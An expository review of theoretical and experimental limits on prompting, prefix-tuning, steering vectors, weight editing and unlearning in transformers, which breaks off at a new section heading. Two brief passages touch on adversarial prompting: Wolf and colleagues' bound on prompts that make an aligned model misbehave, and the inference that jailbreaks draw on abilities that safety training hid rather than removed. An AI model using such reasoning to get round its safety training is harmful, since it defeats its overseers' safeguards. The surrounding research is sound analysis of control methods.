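# Using Transformer Architecture to Rule Out Steering, Editing and Unlearning Methods in Advance

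## What it means to rule out a method from the architecture

A prefix is a set of trained vectors placed in front of a language model's input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix cannot change how an attention layer divides its attention among the words of the input. They concluded that a prefix can bring out skills the model already has, but may be unable to teach it a new task that requires a new attention pattern.

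Their reasoning is an architectural argument, which argues from a model's structure, rather than from trying a method, that the method cannot do something. The structure here is the transformer, the type of neural network behind essentially all current large language models. The methods change what such a model does by intervening on its inputs, its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) or its weights (the numbers set by training). Such arguments are appealing because a valid proof from the architecture also covers attempts nobody has made on models nobody has trained, while an experiment shows only that one attempt failed on one model. Whether the proof is valid depends a good deal on the details of the transformer.

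### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the vector at position *i* starts out as

$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where WE gives a vector for the token itself and PE a vector for its place in the sequence.

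After the embedding, each position keeps one running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, and nothing else changes the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

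Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive weights summing to one, and the head's output is the correspondingly weighted sum of values:

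$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth trained matrix. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. For instance, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in all text-generating models. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Many architectural arguments work by showing that a method can affect only one of these jobs.

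The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. It computes $\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. One attention layer followed by one MLP makes a block, and a block updates the stream as follows:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(N(x))_i, \qquad x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(N(y_i)).$$

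The *N* stands for normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Theorists often leave it out. Kolaitis and Sengupta omit it from their equations, but warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how it is modelled. Elhage and colleagues absorb most of it into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a scaling factor that varies with the input. Strictly speaking, theorems that omit *N* or assume unlimited numerical precision are about a slightly different model from the transformers used in practice.

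After the last block, an output matrix turns the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Everything that influences the next token has to pass through that one vector, which is a bottleneck because its limited width restricts what can pass through.

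The residual stream is narrow in the same sense. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Networks get around this limit through superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, so changing one feature also disturbs others whose directions overlap with it.

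### What each method may touch

Prompts and prefixes change only the context and leave the model's weights unchanged. An ordinary prompt is a string of tokens. A soft prompt replaces token embeddings at the first layer with trained vectors, which need not correspond to any word. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) defines a method that puts such vectors at every layer and trains nothing else. Petrov and colleagues rank the three from least to most general. Every token prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are token embeddings, and every soft prompt is a prefix whose deeper vectors are the ones the model would have computed anyway, but the reverse is not true in either case. A limit on prefix-tuning is therefore also a limit on prompting, while a limit on prompting may not apply to prefix-tuning.

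A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream while the model runs. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered state at position *i* of some chosen layer as

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v,$$

where *F* is the model's ordinary computation from the earlier states and the current token $s_i$, $\Theta$ stands for the weights, *v* is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. Practitioners usually get *v* by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one mean from the other. The weights stay as they were, and the addition is the same whatever the input. Its effect is not: *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that what a fixed vector does to the output depends on the state it meets and on the layers that follow.

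Small differences in what a method has access to can change what it is able to do. Adding a constant vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just afterwards, because the sum is the same. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers corrections that are recomputed from the model's state. If the MLP's output happens to be zero for every input, a correction computed from that output alone is constant, while one computed from the whole stream can still vary with the input.

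A weight edit replaces a matrix *W* with $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is chosen to alter one fact or behaviour. The other matrices, the layout of the network and the input stay fixed, but the change applies to every input the model processes, including unrelated ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change to each matrix to a low rank *r* by writing $\Delta = BA$, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

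Unlearning differs from steering and editing because it is defined by its aim rather than its means: to change a trained model so that it no longer has a given body of knowledge or ability. An unlearning method may alter any weight, but it must leave the architecture and everything else the model can do unchanged. Since no weight is out of reach, an argument against unlearning needs a premise about how the model stores what it has learned, for example that the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share the same directions.

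### The form of the argument

Written out in full, an architectural argument has four steps. In the case of prefixes they run like this:

1. A fact about the structure: softmax divides all of a position's weights by the same total, so the ratio between two of them depends only on their own two scores.
2. A fact about what the method can touch: a prefix adds new positions to attend to, and leaves the query and key matrices as they are.
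3. An internal limit that follows: with the layer's input held the same, the prefix can draw attention away from the input as a whole, but cannot redistribute it within the input.
4. A conclusion about behaviour: the model cannot learn, from a prefix, a task that needs a different pattern.

The limit on what a method can change inside the network is algebraic and usually has a complete proof, but the conclusion about behaviour usually does not. That conclusion also requires that the behaviour depends on the internal change in question, and that no other route through the network leads to the same output. Petrov and colleagues supported their conclusion about behaviour with an experiment on a transformer with one layer and one head, which is so small that it offers few other routes. They first trained it to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending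 order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. They wrote that prefixes "may not" teach such tasks, and left the question of how far the limits apply to large pretrained models to later work.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that for any function in a broad class of continuous functions, there is almost surely a soft prompt that makes a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate it. The prompt's vectors act as stored examples, and the layer averages the stored answers, giving more weight to examples close to the query. This does not contradict the theorem about prefixes, because the input is a single token. There is no attention within the input to redistribute, and the prompt supplies all the variety. The internal limit holds exactly but does not restrict behaviour on this class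 of tasks, which shows how wide the gap between the two can be.

Some works claim all four steps in their strongest form. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) computes an accuracy ceiling from a model's layer count and embedding width, and states that beyond a critical depth of reasoning no training will change it, whatever the adapter rank, sample size or loss function. Guo estimates the critical depth at 19 to 31 across twelve architectures. Fine-tuning on solutions of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points. That result fits the claim but tests only one training recipe, so the claim about all training has to rest on the proof. Guo also reports that systems equipped with tools outperform reasoning models on some software tasks, so even if the claim is correct, the ceiling applies to the network and not to a system built around it.

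### Distinctions needed to judge such an argument

The network $y = wx$ has a single weight. For some weights, such as $w = 2$, it turns 3 into 6. For all weights, it turns 0 into 0. For typical weights, meaning every $w$ except 0, it gives different outputs for different inputs. Results about transformers can likewise hold for some, all or typical weights, and summaries often obscure which kind a proof establishes. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function of bounded steepness, given a suitable prompt. This result about some weights refutes the claim that prompts are weak in every transformer, but it leaves open what they can do in a particular model. Hsu and Lai object to results of this type because nothing guarantees that training will find such weights,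 or even come near them. The theorem about prefixes, by contrast, holds for all weights.

The clearest theorem about typical weights is in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely leave the model in different internal states. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic (it equals its own Taylor series around every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states is enough to rule out the first case. Exceptions exist. For example, if two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping them changes nothing. But a random draw of weights has probability zero of landing on an exception. Trained weights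 are no longer a random draw, so the paper needs a separate theorem to show that a finite number of gradient descent steps does not lead to one of these exceptions. Hsu and Lai's theorem has not been extended to training in this way, so it applies only to untrained networks.

Building on work by Nikolaou's group, Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. There are only countably many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector will practically never land on one. The theorem is hard to fault as an exact statement, but Mishra and colleagues leave for later the question of how close a prompt can come. That question matters more for control, because a nearby state may well produce the same text. A distant state may too, since many different states lead to the same next token.

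A limit proved for one layer may not hold for the whole network. A single linear layer cannot compute the absolute value of a number, but two with a ReLU between them can, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Wang and colleagues constructed, for a given single transformer layer, datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise, but they had to add conditions for deeper networks. The theorem about prefixes also weakens with depth, since a prefix at one layer does alter the attention pattern of the next, though only in a restricted way. Similarly, a limit proved for one pass through the network may not hold when the model generates text over many passes. A model that writes out intermediate steps feeds its own output back in as input, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this makes transformers strictly more powerful.

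A model's expressivity, meaning what it can represent, is different from what training will find. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, makes this point about the proof that prefixes can turn a suitable transformer into a universal approximator. The proof constructs the prefix by hand, without optimisation, and implies nothing about whether one could be learned in practice. Proving that a method can represent something does not by itself show that training will succeed. But a genuine limit on expressivity is enough to rule a method out, without any theory of training, because training cannot find what the method cannot represent.

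Finally, some limits are proved outright and others depend on a conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the inference from it is still valid but no longer rules out any method. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) argued that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, models whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the input length cannot do certain tasks that a standard transformer can. SETH is a conjecture about *k*-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions on *k* variables each. As *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) states it, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in time $O(2^{(1-\varepsilon)n})$.

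In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Cook reported in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). SETH is a stronger hypothesis that implies ETH, so it is false too. As Szeider explains in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis now rests on a false premise. Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer's memory, so it has not made SAT solvers faster. The refutation doesn't show that the faster architectures can do the tasks in question, but it removes the support for the claim that they cannot, so the question is open again.

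### Other grounds for expecting a method to fail

Many doubts about control methods are not based on architecture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses measurements to study why steering vectors work for some behaviours and not others. It traces the failures to how trained models represent those behaviours, which is not always along a single straight direction. This is evidence about particular models and vectors, and a better vector could change the result. An extrapolated trend is even weaker evidence. If a model gets worse with every hundred edits, one can project when it will become useless, but that trend depends on the editing method, and nothing in the transformer architecture forces the next method to follow it.

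Limits can also come from the training data. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports on networks pretrained to predict tosses of coins with random biases. A soft prompt could turn such a network into an ideal predictor for one particular coin, but not for a mixture of two coins. Some methods that change the weights could handle the mixture. In theory, the soft prompt's limit comes from the pretraining distribution. A transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention layers, behaved very similarly, so the attention mechanism is probably not the cause.

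*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a statistical impossibility result that treats the model as a black box. It describes the model as a probability distribution over text and splits it into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved part, $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$. If $\alpha$ is above zero, however small, and the two parts differ by at least $\beta$ per sentence in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are), then some prompt of $\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$ sentences makes the whole model behave as badly as the ill-behaved part, to within $\epsilon$. The proof does not use attention, layers or residual streams, so it would apply equally to any other text generator that splits in this way. The split is the weak point of the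 result, because Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract the two parts from a real model and tested their predictions on fine-tuned stand-ins.

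## Whether prompts and prefixes can change what a model attends to

A trained vector placed in front of the input can draw attention away from the other tokens, but it cannot change the ratios between their attention weights. Suppose that one position in the input gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another. If the added vector takes half of the attention, those two weights fall to 0.35 and 0.15, and their ratio is still 7 to 3. Petrov and colleagues prove this for any softmax attention layer, whatever its weights, and most of their case against prefix-tuning depends on it.

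### The theorem for one layer

The proof is short. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between positions *i* and *j* of the input, and let $Z_i = \sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}$ be the total by which softmax divides. A prefix vector *p* has a score of its own, $s_{ip}$, and adds one term to that total. The new weights on the input are therefore

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + Z_i} = (1 - A_i)\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + Z_i},$$

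where $A_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. Every weight on the input shrinks by the same factor. If $t_i$ is the weighted sum of values that the head computed before, the new sum is

$$t'_i = A_i\,W_V\,p + (1 - A_i)\,t_i.$$

The prefix mixes a constant vector into the head's output, much like adding a steering vector, except that the amount varies by position.

Suppose the two tokens have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 10 and 20. The weighted sum is 13, or 17 if the values are swapped while the scores stay the same. Reversing the attention weights would change these results to 17 and 13, making the first larger. A prefix that takes half the attention and has the value 30 changes them to 21.5 and 23.5. A different prefix could move both results much further, but the second would always be larger than the first, so no prefix can have the same effect as reversing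 the weights. Full fine-tuning does not have this restriction, because it can change the query and key matrices and, through them, each score separately.

With several prefix vectors, the constant vector becomes a weighted average of several vectors, with weights that depend on the query at position *i*. A prefix of ten vectors can in principle push the output in ten independent directions. Petrov and colleagues studied a ten-vector prefix trained for emotion classification on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that much of this freedom went unused. In the first layer, the way attention was divided among the ten vectors hardly varied between inputs, so they acted like a single vector. They suspect this happens because each vector must both attract attention through the key matrix and set the direction of the push through the value matrix, and these two requirements conflict.

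The algebra also held in a test on LLaMA, a large model from Meta. In one head of the first layer, adding a prefix did not change the attention over the input once that attention was rescaled to sum to one. This confirms the theorem in a case where its main condition holds, which is that the layer receives the same input with or without the prefix. The theorem also covers ordinary prompts that come before the input, but not automatically those placed after it, because their states in deeper layers depend on the input.

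### What prefixes taught small transformers

Petrov and colleagues studied whether the fixed ratio matters for behaviour, using small transformers that they trained from scratch. Most of the tasks start from a string of ten digits between 0 and 7. The double histogram task replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Pretrained on | Layers | Target task | Prefix | Change to the weights |
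|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | 1 | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four digit tasks | 1 | One of the four | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| Four digit tasks | 40 | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 93% | Not tested |
| Four digit tasks | 40 | Double histogram | 1% | Not tested |
| Four digit tasks | 4 | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |
| English–German word pairs | 4 | English–Spanish word pairs | 0.18% | 94.8% (rank-4 LoRA) |

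The sorting result fits the theorem closely. The pretrained model attended first to the smallest digits. Full fine-tuning made it attend first to the largest, and cut its accuracy on ascending order from 91% to 0%. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest digits, and its answers were sorted in neither order.

The second experiment shows that a prefix can elicit (bring out) an ability the model already has. The model was pretrained on four tasks in equal proportion (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2), with nothing to indicate which one was wanted. Without a prefix it could only guess, and got each task right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to select any of the four. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers at once, in different parts of the residual stream, and that the constant vector makes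 the MLP select one of them. The activations support this. Without a prefix they were unrelated to the answer the model was about to give, and with one they formed a separate cluster for each task.

A prefix could also combine two known skills, scoring 93% on sorting and then adding, but it could not teach the double histogram. That task isn't hard, since two layers with two heads can solve it exactly. The prefix also had enough trainable parameters, since a LoRA update with exactly as many reached 92%, while the 12-vector prefix scored 0%.

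The LoRA comparison shows that prefixes are weaker than weight changes of equal size, but it undercuts the explanation for that weakness. Petrov and colleagues applied the LoRA update only to the MLPs, so the query and key matrices did not change and the first layer's attention pattern stayed the same, as it does with a prefix. Later layers could attend differently only because their inputs had changed, and a prefix changes those inputs too. Since LoRA learned the double histogram without changing the attention matrices, the prefix's failure to learn it can't be explained by its inability to change them.

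The word-pair experiment raises a similar doubt. The model had memorised German translations for about 4,900 English words, and the task was to memorise the Spanish ones instead. With a 66-vector prefix, the model translated about ten words correctly, all of them spelled the same in English and Spanish. The task has no obvious need for a new attention pattern, since the model reads the same English words as before. It does require storing thousands of new spellings, and a prefix may be a bad place for them.

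In the paper's appendix, Petrov and colleagues test prefixes on a task that requires counting, which none of the four pretraining tasks involves. The model must set to zero every digit that occurs fewer than *N* times, where *N* is the first digit of the string. Models with 16 and 32 layers still reached about 50% accuracy with a 100-vector prefix. The researchers call this surprising and concede that combining known skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

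### From one layer to the whole model

The theorem holds a layer's input fixed. In the second layer that is no longer the case, because the prefix has already changed the first layer's output. Petrov and colleagues work out what follows for two attention layers in a row. Write $\mu = W_V p$ for the constant vector from the first layer, and $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the second layer's combined query and key matrix. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions *i* and *j* in the second layer becomes

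$$(1-A_i)(1-A_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + A_i(1-A_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + A_j(1-A_i)\,t_i^\top H \mu + A_i A_j\,\mu^\top H \mu.$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second term depends on the content of position *j* but not on that of position *i*. A prefix in the first layer can therefore make all positions in the second layer attend more to tokens of a certain kind. For example, it could create a general preference for large digits, which a prefix could not do in the one-layer sorting model. The prefix still cannot replace *H*, as full fine-tuning can, so it cannot add a new rule for matching queries with keys.

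Even this weaker limit applies only to a simplified network without MLPs, residual connections or normalisation. An MLP between the two layers can turn a uniform shift into one that differs from token to token, and the second layer's scores then need not have the form above. For deeper networks, Petrov and colleagues argue that learning by this route is likely to be inefficient, because at each layer the trained vectors interact with the input only through the attention score, a single number per position, and everything else in the computation is fixed. They offer this as a plausibility argument and leave a formal analysis to later work.

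The abstract of the first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper, from 2023, stated that prefix-tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. The published abstract weakens this to "potentially less expressive", although the introduction still describes full fine-tuning as "strictly more powerful". The mathematics supports the weaker wording. For real transformers, Petrov and colleagues proved a limit on the first layer, and on each later layer only for a given input to that layer.

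Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, tested the explanation on larger models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and plotted the attention in its final layer, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. The pattern over the input clearly differed from the original model's. The prefixes still performed badly, so the researchers concluded that an inability to change attention did not explain the poor performance.

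The evidence is thin. The plots come from one example per dataset. A second measurement compares the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without tuning, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. A 32-vector prefix lowered the similarity to 0.82, while LoRA lowered it only to 0.998. But this measures a layer's output, which a prefix shifts even where the attention pattern stays the same. Still, it is unsurprising that prefixes alter attention deep in a network, since the formula for two layers already predicts it. The inference about performance is less secure, because a prefix may change the attention pattern a great deal and still be unable to produce the one a task needs.

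### The trade-off inside the softmax

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to explain why prefix-tuning did well in early tests but does badly now. They compared a 32-vector prefix with LoRA, training each on one example per class. On questions about dates with six possible answers, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 21% with the prefix and 67% with LoRA. On sorting Reddit comments into 28 emotion classes, it scored 6% with the prefix and 36% with LoRA. The gaps were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 52% against 61% on dates and 21% against 27% on emotions. They report one learning rate and no search for the best rate for each method, so poor tuning may explain some of the difference.

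They attribute the problem to $A_i$, the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Attention over the prefix and the input always sums to one, so more attention to the prefix means less to the input. If all scores are equal, 32 prefix vectors take half of the attention when the input has 32 tokens. When it has 3,168 tokens, they take 1% and have almost no effect. Training can counteract this by giving the prefix higher scores. Raising them by about 4.6 restores the prefix's share to one half on the long input, but the same prefix then takes 99% on the short input and leaves almost no attention for what the user wrote. A prefix therefore can't work well at both lengths unless its scores adapt to the length of the input.

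This argument also comes from the architecture and uses the same equation as the theorem, but its conclusion is weaker. It does not rule out a prefix that does a task on inputs of roughly one length, and some adaptation to length is possible because scores depend on the query.

Wang, Chen and colleagues took the prefix out of the softmax so that it no longer competes with the input for attention. Their method computes attention over the input as usual and then adds a term $\phi(q_i)^\top M$, where $\phi$ is a simple fixed function of the query and *M* is a trained matrix. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it scored 71% on the dates and 45% on the emotions in the tests above, better than LoRA on both.

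With the new method, as with a prefix, the ratio of any two attention weights on a given layer input is the same as in the original model. If the method still matches LoRA, the fixed ratio cannot be much of an obstacle on these tasks, which is better evidence against the original explanation than the attention plots are. It is weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the method both ends the competition and uses an *M* that can express many more functions of the query than a few dozen prefix vectors can. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the vectors that each method adds and found that those from the new method spread over many more directions. They acknowledge that they have not tested the parts of the design separately, so the improvement may come from the extra expressivity rather than from ending the competition.

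### Universal prompts and examples that no prompt can memorise

While some researchers proved limits on prompting, others proved that prompts can make a transformer compute almost anything. Most of these results do not conflict, because they concern different sets of weights.

Petrov and colleagues prove results of both kinds in the same paper. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they construct a transformer in which one soft prompt vector can determine the answer to every one-token question. There are $V^V$ such sets of answers, and a single ordinary token can select at most *V* of them. The vector serves as a lookup table of answers, and the model reads out the entry for the question. The attention pattern doesn't have to change, because the model always attends to the same two positions. In a 2024 follow-up, they found weights with which a prefixed transformer can approximate any sequence-to-sequence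 function. According to Hsu and Lai, the follow-up also derives how fast the approximation improves for a model with a single attention head.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved their universality theorem in 2023 by restricting inputs and outputs to a fine grid, which leaves a finite though enormous number of possible functions. They number these functions and build a transformer that contains all of them and runs the one whose number is given in the prompt. Any function of bounded steepness is close to one of these, so with a fine enough grid, some prompt will produce it to within any chosen error. This is in a sense an extreme case of elicitation, because the prompt only selects a function that is already in the weights.

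Their negative result starts from a single transformer layer that is given in advance. It needs only two training examples, $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$, which end in the same token. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the attention outputs at $x_0$ without a prompt, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the outputs that would lead to the two desired answers. The prompt contributes some vector *u* at $x_0$, and since the query is $x_0$ in both examples, *u* is the same in both. By the equation for $t'_i$, a prompt that gets both examples right must satisfy

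$$a_1 = (1-A_1)\,t_1 + A_1 u, \qquad a_2 = (1-A_2)\,t_2 + A_2 u,$$

with both shares strictly between 0 and 1. Now choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ so that $t_1$ and $t_2$ are perpendicular to each other and to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. By the first equation, *u* has a negative component along $t_1$. By the second, that component is zero. So no such *u* exists, and a longer prompt doesn't help, because the argument never uses the prompt's length.

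The full proof must also account for the MLP, which could in principle turn many different attention outputs into the same answer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues assume that only a few attention outputs can lead to the same answer, and show that this holds when the MLP's weights are small enough. In a test with ten-dimensional tokens, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point. Training the MLP brought the error almost to zero, as did a rank-2 LoRA update to it.

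The fixed mix $t_i$ can therefore affect what a layer computes in ways that no prompt can compensate for. The proof does not extend to deep networks, for which Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have a different result with stronger conditions. If no layer's attention block or MLP ever amplifies a difference between two inputs, the whole network is invertible, so two different inputs can never produce exactly the same output. No prompt can then make the model memorise a dataset that assigns the same output to two different inputs. The condition holds only for prompts of limited size, and Wang, Chauhan and colleagues found that the size of a soft prompt trained on LLaMA-7B kept growing until the loss levelled off. A language model also doesn't need exactly equal outputs to produce the right token for both inputs.

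Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also count parameters. For a single layer, they show that some datasets of *n* examples cannot be memorised with a prompt of fewer than *n* vectors, or *nd* trained numbers in a model of width *d*. LoRA can memorise them with a number of the same order. This does not prove that LoRA is more efficient, because the minimum for prompts is of the same order as the amount known to be enough for LoRA. They say only that the result may partly explain why prompts do worse in practice.

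The positive results for constructed transformers are compatible with the negative results because they hold only for some weights, while the negative results hold for all. That explanation does not cover the theorem of Hsu and Lai, which holds for almost every random choice of weights. Their theorem is compatible with the prefix theorem because its input is a single token, and their construction shows what the prefix theorem leaves open. Hsu and Lai find the prompt vector for each stored example by solving a small set of linear equations. They then raise all the prompt's scores together, so that $A_i$ approaches 1 and the input's contribution $(1-A_i)\,t_i$ vanishes. This leaves the average over the prompt vectors, which can approximate any function in their class because the weights in that average depend on the query.

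A long enough prefix can therefore compute nearly any function of a single position's own state. If the input is one token, that state contains all the information in the input, but with a longer input the first layer needs $t_i$ to bring in information from other positions, and $t_i$ vanishes as $A_i$ approaches 1. This is an extreme case of the trade-off described by Wang, Chen and colleagues.

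Universality requires a long prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in Hsu and Lai's theorem shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+D)}$, where *n* is the number of prompt vectors, *D* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary, and $\alpha$ (at most 1) describes how smooth the function is. For $\alpha = 1$, making the squared error ten times smaller requires a prompt about 32 times as long in one dimension and a million times as long in ten. This weakness isn't specific to prompts, since no other method that learns such functions from noisy examples can do much better in the worst case. But because the prompts must be so long, the theorem gives little reason to expect useful prompts for untrained networks on complicated inputs.

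All of these positive results use soft prompts or specially built models. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts made of ordinary tokens and proves a limit that holds for every transformer. For certain sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a given accuracy if the prompt's length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. The proof finds two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, until the model can no longer answer them differently. If the answers have a maximum length, there is a transformer that can be prompted to give every possible set of them with the given accuracy.

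The mechanism is again competition for attention. A fixed model has a finite vocabulary, which caps the score any token can get, so a prompt of ordinary tokens cannot raise its scores without limit as a soft prompt can. Yu and colleagues derive one problem for very short prompts and another for very long ones. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on, and the average error per token stays almost the same as without the prompt. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model gives practically the same answer to two questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

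The theorem does not establish how long is too long for any actual model. People regularly ask a chatbot different questions about the same long document and get different answers, so the limit for current models must be well beyond the lengths in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a prompt of polynomial length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Unless P equals NP, no efficient procedure will always find a good prompt when one exists.

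### A rival explanation from pretraining

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* arrives at similar limits without considering attention at all. It treats a well-trained model as an ideal statistical predictor. Such a model has seen many tasks $\tau$ during pretraining, and it predicts the next token by averaging over them:

$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\,d\tau.$$

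A prompt is extra evidence about which task to perform. It can shift the weights $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ towards one task, but it cannot give weight to a task that had none in pretraining.

In that paper's coin experiments, the ideal predictor after pretraining on coins of every possible bias gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+k+2)$ once it has seen *h* heads and *k* tails. A long prompt with one head for every four tails turns it into a nearly perfect predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No sequence of heads and tails can do the same for a coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, because the evidence always concentrates belief around one bias, and this target needs belief split between two. The right prediction for this coin is 0.68 after one head and just under 0.8, the upper limit, after ten heads in a row. The unprompted predictor gives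 0.67 and then 0.92, so it starts well and then overshoots. A prompt of ten heads and ten tails stops the overshoot but makes the predictor adjust too slowly, giving 0.52 after one head and 0.66 after ten.

This argument does not apply to soft prompts, because a vector that corresponds to no token is not evidence about anything. A soft prompt of six vectors predicted the single coin better than the best sequence of six tokens, and soft prompts could make even untrained transformers predict fairly well. Their failure on the mixture of two coins is an empirical result from small networks, and the paper states that the limits of soft prompts outside the statistical theory are still unclear.

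The statistical account also predicts the main failures that Petrov and colleagues found. Their sorting model had never seen a descending sort, and none of their models had seen the double histogram, so neither task had any prior weight for a prompt to increase. These failures therefore fit both explanations. The successful LoRA update on the MLPs favours the statistical one, because the update changed the model's weights but not its attention matrices. Neither explanation easily accounts for the model that partly learned to count.

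On either account, prompts mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Petrov and colleagues infer that if a prompt cannot teach a model new harmful behaviour, then a prompt that makes a safety-trained model misbehave must be using an ability that safety training hid rather than removed. This inference is reasonable for abilities as specific as sorting in a new order. It is harder to apply to large models, because a prompt can combine known skills and because, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* points out, it is hard to say what counts as a substantially new task when nobody explicitly knows the model's pretraining distribution.

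## Which outputs and internal states a prompt can reach

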